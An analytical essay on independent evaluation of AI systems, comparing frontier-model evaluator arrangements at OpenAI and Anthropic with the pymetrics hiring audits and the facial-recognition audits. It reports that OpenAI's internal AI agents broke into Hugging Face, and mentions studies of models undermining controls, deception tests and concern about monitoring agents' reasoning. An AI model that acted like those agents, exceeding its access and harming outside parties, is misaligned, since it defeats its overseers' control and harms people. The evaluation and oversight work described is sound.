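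Accenture's evaluators were also to have "employee-like" access at Anthropic, the widest access that any developer had announced. Anthropic was still talking with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money to try out "elements" of embedded evaluation. A large consulting firm can probably supply people and security faster than a non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, so payment may not explain the difference. Still, an evaluator that insists on funding its own work has to raise the money before it can start.

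### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate a hack that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had let researchers from the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident.

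Korbak and Balesni both wrote that OpenAI linked their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that on his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

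OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Its 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. The company gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Balesni invited it to send them its specific concerns in writing, but said he didn't expect it to.

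The public record does not settle who is right, but in both accounts, contact with an outside evaluator was part of the case against the researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with a third-party safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. Even if OpenAI acted properly, an employee who reads both accounts may reasonably decide to say less to evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

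An evaluator inside a company depends on it in a way that fees don't reflect, because it learns where to look partly from the company's employees. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR, but that did not happen.

### What OpenAI had agreed by December

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. The terms differ for each assessor.

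Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the six weeks. Disputes can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

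Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the assessment's scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI said a second METR assessment had been agreed only preliminarily.

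OpenAI said the main audience for Goodfire's work would be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, and relayed a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but most financial auditors would face questions if they examined a company that had recently considered buying them.

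This was less than Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI responded, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion. Neither Apollo's four months nor Transluce's six weeks will end before 2027, so the quality of their findings is not yet known.

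OpenAI's selection counts against the simplest version of the credit-rating story. Mowshowitz, who was critical of the terms, called the four assessors good picks. METR had helped to write the August report on the Hugging Face hack, which embarrassed OpenAI badly, and OpenAI signed with METR again within three months. A company looking for a lenient assessor would have chosen someone else. OpenAI may have chosen them to protect its reputation, since a lenient assessor would have convinced nobody after that summer. If so, the developer's freedom to choose will matter more once the public stops watching.

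### Whether refusing payment is enough

Developers and evaluators can defend the present arrangements on practical grounds. Few people can do this work, so a regulator that assigned evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would have a short list to draw from. Evaluators also specialize, and a group that tests whether models help with biological weapons can't easily take over a study of whether models scheme. A central fund could eventually pay for more evaluators, but not soon enough to help with models about to be released.

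Another part of the defence is that evaluation needs a developer's goodwill. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. The Hugging Face investigation supports the case for cooperation, because METR took no money for it, OpenAI gave the researchers access, and the report was unflattering. But the attack had already hit another company, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than if no outsider had noticed the fault.

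Evaluators' skills are scarce, but this apparently gives them little leverage over developers, who are free to release a model without an outside evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four, so it cut down its assessment to fit. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

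Some evaluators refuse payment from developers, which is the strongest reply to the charge that they are hired guns. Refusing removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, and it means an evaluator can still pay its staff if the relationship ends. This gives these evaluators an advantage over Accenture, and over Apollo when it charges.

An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on the companies it evaluates. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. A group set up to study the newest models has little to study if companies don't invite it, and its donors would notice. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let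 us back in." She did not name them or say whether they took fees. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that, besides pay, it also matters whether an auditor suffers for publishing an unfavourable report.

A central fund would therefore make the most difference to evaluators that now charge developers. It would change little for METR or Transluce, which already decline fees but still need the developer's permission to begin. They would benefit more from the other half of the Gujarat design, in which someone other than the plant chose the auditor. The law required plants in Gujarat to admit an auditor. Kokotajlo wants a law that would similarly require AI developers to admit evaluators and would specify how extensive the evaluation must be.

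## What the evaluation is allowed to ask: the pymetrics hiring audits

Even an independent evaluator answers only the question it agreed on with the developer. Pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers, is an unusually well-documented case of how much this matters. A university team passed its software in 2020, and a commercial auditor passed it in 2023. Nobody has shown that either audit answered its own question incorrectly, but in 2026 outside researchers with the results of four million applications reported that about one in ten of the positions they could test fell short of a US discrimination standard for Black applicants.

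### How pymetrics screened applicants

US discrimination law prohibits employers from rejecting people because of their race or sex. An employer can also get into legal trouble for using a procedure that looks neutral but rejects far more people from one group than from another, which lawyers call disparate or adverse impact. Regulators check for this with the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the procedure selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to blame on chance, the procedure shows adverse impact. That is not illegal in itself, but it can be enough to start an investigation.

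Applicants to pymetrics' clients played short online games, twelve of them standard, that were meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. For each position, the employer had some of its good performers, typically 50 to 100, play the same games. pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like those employees. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a person was unlikely to review anyone the model did not recommend.

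The company said that it removed bias from every model before using it. Staff tested each new model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had reported their race and sex, with equal numbers from each category. If the impact ratio was below 0.8, they reworked the model, and if they could not fix it, they were supposed to abandon it.

### The Northeastern agreement

In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for a team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson to check this claim. The contract defined fairness by two conditions. Every model pymetrics considered ready had to reach a ratio of 0.8 for sex and race, and pymetrics had to hold back any model that could not.

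The company paid the university $104,465. Wilson's team had thought hard about whether to take money at all. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, explain that payment would raise fair doubts about their objectivity, but that a precedent of free audits would shut out anyone who could not afford to work for nothing, and would lean on the unpaid labour of graduate students. They settled on a grant to the university instead of fees to themselves, with all the money in hand before they delivered their findings. (The team's final report calls the payments "up-front". The contract provided for three instalments, the last of them due within 30 days after the project ended, which was still before the deadline for the report.)

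Most of the other terms protected the auditors. Wilson alone decided how to do the work, and the team did not tell pymetrics which tests it would run. pymetrics could read a draft 30 days before publication and remove trade secrets, but it could not otherwise edit the text or withhold the results. If the draft reported a fault, the company could start fixing it and have the report mention the fix. Wilson also promised not to take a job with pymetrics' competitors. He has posted the contract, the budget, the non-compete agreement and a lightly redacted final report online in *Algorithm Audits*, so anyone can check these terms.

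This arrangement compares well with most that frontier evaluators have made public. It was a second-party audit, since pymetrics commissioned and paid for it, but the terms dealt with the obvious ways a paying client might bias the result.

### What the auditors found

The auditors had good access to the system. pymetrics gave them the source code and eight of the working files in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template. Six came from recent client jobs, and pymetrics had picked five of those at random. The eighth came with the data behind the model, and the auditors spent most of their effort on it.

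The auditors found that the code calculated the four-fifths ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as an input. They then tested whether a client could get a biased model past the check by manipulating the training data, for example by supplying data from one employee posing as fifty, or from staff who were nearly all of one race. None of the manipulations they tried worked. The software either still produced an acceptable model or stopped without producing one.

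The auditors also found two possible problems. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the fairness check and uploading a model anyway. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. Some groups of players also left more gaps in their data than others, and pymetrics filled every gap with the middle value for all players. That could have distorted the fairness check, so the auditors repeated it with other ways of filling gaps. The model they tested still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

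Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to the limits they had set out.

### What they had agreed to leave alone

Before starting, the audit team agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness, or the race and sex categories that pymetrics used. It also agreed not to test combinations of these categories, such as Black women. pymetrics had been interested in those combinations, but US regulators did not recognise them as a category, and the company saw legal risk in choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the law did not set.

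The auditors did not examine whether the games measured anything that matters at work, saying that as computer scientists they were not equipped to judge this. They also could not vouch for models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients.

For applicants, the most important omission was what happened after a model went live. The auditors worried that the bias group might not resemble the people who would apply for a given job, and they had no direct way to check. They were partly reassured by pymetrics' statement that it re-tested its models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The contract's work plan called for pymetrics to walk them through this yearly review, but the published paper lists it among the things they did not audit.

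So the audit's answer rested, at its weakest point, on a procedure that nobody outside the company had examined.

### The 2023 audit and the trouble with pooling

By 2023 pymetrics belonged to Harver, another hiring-technology company. That June the auditing firm BABL AI audited its software under New York City's hiring-audit law. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), pymetrics ran the tests itself, in April, on applications from 2022. BABL AI checked the company's statements and documents, interviewed staff, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data. The privacy assessments of Google took the same approach.

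BABL AI passed the software on each of its three headings and overall. The impact ratio was 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, both well above 0.8. The firm said it was not certifying the software as "bias-free".

pymetrics had calculated those ratios by pooling applicants for many different jobs, at many employers, into one table, with a single ratio for each group. A small invented example shows how pooling can affect the ratios.

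| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Position B | 180 of 300 | 180 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 0.91 |

Position A fails badly, and its gap of 20 points among 200 people is too large to be luck. But Position B has three times as many applicants and treats both groups alike, so combining the two raises the ratio to 0.91, which passes. The Black applicants for Position A gain nothing from the fair treatment of applicants for Position B. In an undated audit summary, Harver uses a colour scale that labels any ratio between 0.9 and 1 "No Evidence of Bias", which would include the combined figure.

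Pooling can also make opposite gaps cancel out. If a system recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still match.

Pooling data across jobs gives a steadier figure and makes it possible to include positions that attract too few applicants from a given group to test separately. A vendor that serves hundreds of employers may also reasonably want one number for its product. The city's official example of how to calculate the ratios appears to merge all the data, as BABL AI did. But the federal guidelines call for judging each job separately, and each applicant applies to a particular job.

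### One position at a time

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, did the calculation separately for each position. pymetrics had given them its records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They first pooled all the records, as the company had, and agreed with its arithmetic. The software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.90.

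Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test the result for Black applicants, and 82 of those (10.62 per cent) showed adverse impact. Because a few positions out of hundreds will fail by chance alone, they used a statistical correction that holds the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent. Without it, 136 positions would have failed.

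The failing positions drew more applications than most. They received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87 per cent of all those that Black applicants made, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The headline of *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mistakenly gives the first percentage as a share of applicants.) If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone through. For Asian applicants, 5.32 per cent of the positions tested showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74 per cent of their applications.

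Sorting positions into broad occupations was not enough to bring this out. Nearly every occupational group still passed, apart from architecture and engineering.

The study has limits. About 60 per cent of applicants had not reported their race, which left many positions with too few people to test. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this makes their count too low, which seems likely. They could not tell whether rejected applicants would have done the job well. They did not know how each employer used the recommendations, though they think an applicant without one was very likely to fail. They do not claim that anyone broke the law. Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

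### Why the 2020 answer can still be right

The 2026 study is compatible with the Northeastern audit. Wilson's team asked whether pymetrics checked its models as it said it did, and found that it did. The team had the code for the check, seven finished models and the full data for one of them, at a time when pymetrics had more than 600 client engagements running.

An applicant wants to know instead whether the model for this job will treat people like her fairly. A model can pass on the bias group and still fail on the people who apply, because the two groups differ. The bias group came from many countries, employers and kinds of work, with each race in equal numbers, while the applicants may all be seeking one analyst job in London. If the Black and white applicants for that job differ in how they play the games, in a way that Black and white players in general do not, the ratio of their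 pass rates will differ from the ratio in the bias group. Checking the code more carefully would not have revealed this.

The pooling problem applies to the company's own published figures and to the 2023 audit, but not to the Northeastern audit. The Northeastern auditors never had all the vendor's data, and they tested models one at a time. They missed the adverse impact because they studied models before release, on a reference group. On their project page, Bommasani and colleagues say that earlier research found little adverse impact because it studied all the vendor's data as a whole, and they link to the Northeastern paper as the example, which isn't quite fair to it.

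The audits also did not examine what happens to one person across several employers. pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so applying to several of its clients did not really give someone several chances. About 10 per cent of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation from any of them. At ten positions the figure was 4 per cent, or around 20 of the 522 applicants who made exactly ten applications. At every number of applications, the rate was higher than it would have been if the decisions had been independent.

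To see whether these people were simply unemployable, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Every one of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. They estimated, though, that an applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. They also re-analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections across companies looked independent.

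An employer sees each rejection as a single decision, so it has no particular reason to order an audit of this, and the people who would want the answer are not anyone's clients.

The 2020 and 2026 audits differed mainly because the 2026 researchers had a broader question, written into their agreement from the start, and records of what the software had done to real applicants. The auditors' independence does not explain the difference, since pymetrics supplied the material both times, under contracts that gave it a 30-day review and no power to change the findings. The 2026 contract had no payment clause, which may have helped.

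pymetrics deserves some credit for that, as few vendors have let outsiders see so much. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will put other companies off sharing data voluntarily, and they ask legislators to consider requiring access. The worry is reasonable. A company that has watched a broad question go badly for a competitor has every reason to offer a narrow one.

### The same choice in frontier testing

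Frontier developers have more freedom than pymetrics had to choose what an evaluation tests. Regulators wrote the four-fifths rule for individual jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues could cite the guidelines to say that the vendor had applied the rule at the wrong level. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no such rule, so an outsider who thinks a developer has left something out has no standard to cite.

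Like *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, developers' published safety frameworks have concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of the systems. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined how much attention other harms receive by comparing developers' reports on their models, including system cards, with evaluations that others carried out after release. Developers' reporting on topics such as bias and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas it had declined over time. Academics and non-profits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not report on things that only the developer knows, such as where the training data came from. A developer may have run a test that its system card leaves out, but readers don't see the result either way.

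The other half of the pymetrics problem, testing the model instead of how it is used, is probably harder to fix. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed people who build, test and study general-purpose models. It concluded that evaluating a model on its own cannot establish that the products built on it are safe for people in real conditions. Since then, evaluators have done far more work on models that use tools and act for long periods. The objection still holds for anything that depends on who the users are, because a test before release takes place before there are any users, just as pymetrics' check took place before there were any applicants.

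Developers of frontier models can pool results too. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 harmful requests, 9,800 in English and 200 in a language with little training data. The model complies with 1 per cent of the English requests and 40 per cent of the others. That is 178 failures, or 1.8 per cent overall. The developer could truthfully report in a system card that the model refused more than 98 per cent of harmful requests, even though anyone who wanted to misuse it would only need to switch languages.

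An average can hide the case that matters in routine figures such as refusal rates and bias scores. Tests for dangerous capabilities are less exposed to this problem because the evaluator is looking for the worst the model can do, so one working cyberattack counts even if ninety-nine other attempts fail.

### Whether stating the limits is enough

Evaluators can reasonably reply that every test is narrow, and that a narrow test is honest if the tester says what it leaves out. Wilson and colleagues devoted a section to their exclusions and argued that nobody can put an audit in context without them. They also thought the audit worked because its scope was narrow. pymetrics had written down a specific claim that could turn out to be false. If the contract had required them to determine whether the software was fair, they would have had to choose among several definitions of fairness, some of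 which are mathematically incompatible, and pymetrics could have disputed any choice.

That seems right about the auditors' conduct. It is also a fair defence of evaluators such as SecureBio, which disclosed that it had cut down its assessment of Astra. If evaluators refused every engagement that was too small, the public would know less.

It works less well for the people who rely on the result. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that when buyers read that a product has passed an audit, "you tend to take that finding at face value". Although she specializes in this field, she said she had also expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, because it had published audits that showed no measurable bias.

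Even careful auditors can make claims that go beyond the scope of their audit. The executive summary of the 2020 report states the scope clearly on its first page, but it closes by confirming that pymetrics' process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The evidence supported this for the bias group. A personnel manager would naturally read it as a claim about job applicants, and for some jobs that claim was not true.

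A statement of limits would be more useful if it named the question readers probably have and said that the evaluator had not answered it. In 2020, that would have meant adding a line beside the word "passed" to say that the team had not checked how the models treated actual applicants for any particular job. A system card could similarly list, next to a low failure rate, the languages, users and products that the tests did not cover.

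## What the evaluator is allowed to see: lessons from facial recognition

Both groups of researchers who examined pymetrics had to wait for the company to hand over its files. The best-known audits of facial recognition needed no such permission because the auditors used the products as any customer could. They named the companies and published the results. These audits show what changes when the developer does not decide what the evaluator sees, as it does in a commissioned evaluation.

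### Auditing a service that anyone can use

By 2017 several companies were selling face-analysis software through an API (application programming interface), which let a customer's program send in a photograph and get back an answer. One feature guessed whether the face was a man's or a woman's. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested this feature in products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service owned by Megvii. The companies did not say what data they had trained on, and none reported how its classifier scored on any existing test set. The researchers could test the products without this information because they needed only photographs for which they already knew the right answer.

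About 80 per cent of the people in one test set then in use, and 86 per cent in another, had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament, from regions that differ widely in typical skin colour. A dermatologist decided which of six standard skin types each face had, and the researchers grouped the three lighter types together and the three darker types together.

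The three services classified between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of faces correctly. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft misclassified 20.8 per cent of them, Face++ 34.5 per cent and IBM 34.7 per cent. Random guessing would have misclassified about 50 per cent. No service misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for more than 60 per cent of each service's errors.

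To check whether the pattern arose because the African parliaments had published poorer photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and included many people of each skin type. The pattern held there too, and Microsoft's service made mistakes only on the darker-skinned women in that group.

Neither author had a contract to audit anyone, so this counts as a third-party audit in the strict sense. But Gebru then worked for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft had the lowest overall error rate of the three companies. A sceptic who questions that result could rebuild the test set from the paper's description and send the photographs to the same three services.

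### Named and unnamed companies

Buolamwini and Gebru followed a practice from computer security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker before the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent IBM, Microsoft and Face++ a version of the paper that did not name the companies. The *New York Times* reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190.

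*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits, which the companies had not received, and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | about 4% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
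| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Kairos and Amazon made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The three companies in the first audit had improved for every group, and most for the group on which they had been least accurate. Their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points.

The contrast between named and unnamed companies is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Their overall error rates in 2018, 8.7 and 6.6 per cent, were already lower than those of IBM and Face++ before the first audit. Even after the first audit named it, IBM was not far ahead of Kairos on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. A comparison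 of five companies chosen this way can't prove that publicity caused the improvements, but it probably did, because IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent. IBM's service gives a confidence score with each answer, and IBM counted only the answers that scored above 99 per cent. In the first audit, the scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so the strict cut-off probably excluded many of the harder faces. A customer who discards answers below that cut-off would see something like IBM's error rate, while one who acts on every answer would see something like the auditors'. Readers could work out why the figures differed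 because both sides had said how they counted.

### Amazon's dispute

Amazon attacked the study outright. The day after the results appeared, it published a reply, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, in which it said that the paper and a press article about it were misleading and drew false conclusions. (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Rekognition is its face-analysis product.)

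VentureBeat reported Amazon's main objections. Matt Wood, who managed AI at AWS, distinguished facial analysis, which finds faces and describes them, from facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, while critics were worried about police use of facial recognition. Amazon also complained that the paper did not make clear what confidence threshold the researchers had applied, and said it had found "no difference" in accuracy across ethnicities when it tested an updated version.

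Wood was right that the two tasks differ, and a service that is bad at guessing sex may still be good at matching faces. But later in 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 algorithms and found a similar gap in matching. When the software judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The result covers the industry as a whole, so it supports the researchers' general worry but does not settle the argument over Rekognition.

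Amazon's complaint about the threshold resembles IBM's way of counting, and the same answer applies to both. Amazon's claim about the updated version may well have been true, since a test of the old version in August 2018 can't contradict a test of a newer one.

At least 25 AI scientists backed the researchers in a letter calling on Amazon to stop selling the technology to the police, as Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* put the number at 26 and described the letter as a rebuttal of Amazon's response. The signatories included Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. In June 2020, during the racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the facial-recognition market, Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until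 a federal law existed, and Amazon paused police use for at least a year. The protests influenced the timing more than any audit did, but by then the evidence had been public for two years.

Throughout the dispute, Amazon could criticise the auditors but could not stop them, because it had no contract with them to cancel and no draft of their work to review.

### What companies fixed and what they closed

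In a follow-up study, *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined whether the repairs went beyond the feature that the auditors had tested. In October 2019 they ran photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, through services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had included. They tested five tasks. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the groups each service handled best and worst.

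| Service | Sex | Age (within 8 years) | Naming the celebrity | Smiling or not | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

On the task that earlier auditors had publicised, Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap left, which fits what Amazon had said about its update. Clarifai's gap was similar to those of 2017. On age, which nobody had audited, Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of nearly 30 points between their best and worst groups. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

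The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Nobody had measured the age feature earlier, so the two companies may have worked on it and found it harder. The celebrities also differed in age: the lighter-skinned women averaged 32 and the darker-skinned men 41. The paper notes that some of the gap between groups may therefore come from age rather than race or sex. Each group also had only twenty people. Clarifai, which nobody had audited, had the smallest gaps on three of the five tasks, so the audited services were not fairer on every task.

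Still, there is strong reason to expect this behaviour. A company learns from an audit which number the public is watching, and improving that number takes less work than improving everything. Developers of language models face the same temptation when evaluators publish their tests.

Auditors who test from outside also have to guess at causes. Raji and colleagues could examine one design choice, the lists of celebrities that each service could name, only because two of the companies had made theirs available in some form. Among the names they could match to an ethnicity, white people made up 37 per cent of Microsoft's list and about 75 per cent of Clarifai's. Amazon did not release its list. An audit that measured only accuracy on a balanced set of 80 faces would not have examined whom each company counted as a celebrity.

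Companies could also make the next audit harder. In September 2019 IBM removed the face feature from its public service, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after Raji and Buolamwini had tested it. This helpfully stopped developers from building on a product with known faults, but it also meant that outsiders would find the software harder to check if large customers went on using it. Social media researchers have had a similar problem. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, note that Twitter became the platform researchers studied most because its API was open, and that it no longer is. Even public access therefore depends on the company, which can withdraw it, though it usually does so after the damaging result is out.

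By 2019 several bills in the US Congress and the British Parliament proposed to regulate facial recognition, and some treated audits like *Gender Shades* as a test that a product could pass to be cleared for use. Raji and colleagues, two of whom had written *Gender Shades*, objected that the goal of an audit is "to expose blind spots rather than validate performance". A bad result can justify halting a product, but in their view doing well on 80 celebrities is not enough to justify its release.

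### Why the method reaches less of a frontier model

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot the way Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's facial recognition service, but the results reveal less. A face classifier shows its weakness when it gets a photograph wrong. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, an outsider can't tell from the refusal alone whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to withhold it. The dangerous-capability question is what the model could do once somebody gets past the safeguards.

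Customers also can't query a model that the developer hasn't released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that such a model can still do harm, for example when a company uses it internally. The Hugging Face hack is such a case, because the agents that broke in were running inside OpenAI. No journalist or academic with an ordinary account could have tested for it.

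Terms of service are another obstacle. People who audited online services already risked breaking them, or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced the risk by acting like a developer trying out the product. But testing whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack requires asking it for that help, which the company's terms forbid. The company can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may not know whether it will also sue.

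For this reason Brundage and colleagues ask governments and developers for "targeted safe harbors", rules that protect people from punishment for testing systems in good faith. They say this protection should require auditors to follow established best practices, and that someone should still be liable for real damage.

The conditions are sensible for people who handle dangerous material, but they could exclude the kind of auditor who did the most in facial recognition. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru were inventing a way to test face software on balanced groups, because there was no established practice. A narrow definition of best practice would protect professional evaluators but not journalists or graduate students. A safe harbour could cover them too, as *Outsider Oversight* proposed for accreditation.

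Even a generous safe harbour would only protect people who use the access they already have, for example to ask a released model forbidden questions. It would not give them an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or the records of how the company trained the model.

### What commissioned evaluators get instead

A commissioned evaluator can get access that a customer cannot. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before the public could query it. But the developer decides which version the evaluator gets, with which tools and for how long. SecureBio, for example, had four business days with Astra.

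Restricted access weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If SecureBio had found in four days that a model could walk a beginner through making a pathogen, the finding would have stood, and more time could only have made it more serious. If it had found nothing, the public would have learned much less, because more days of testing might have changed the answer. The same applies to an evaluator who may not retrain the model to remove its refusals. The principle in *Saving Face* therefore fits frontier testing well, because weak access can give a reason to stop but only a poor reason to go ahead. System cards mostly report tests on models that the developer went on to release, so readers most often see evaluations used for the purpose that weak access supports poorly.

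METR's investigation after the Hugging Face hack went much further than testing a model. It drew on OpenAI's internal records, and METR could not have written its report just by querying a public product. The nearest equivalent in facial recognition would have been IBM opening its training data and development records to Buolamwini and Gebru. They would then have learned why the error rates were so uneven, as well as how uneven they were.

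But the investigators still depended on the company for records. An outsider can check whether a company's files agree with one another and with what other people saw, but it is much harder to know whether a file is missing. In this case, a victim outside OpenAI at least knew about the attack. Someone investigating a failure that stayed inside the company would have had no such check. Outsiders also got this access only after the harm had happened.

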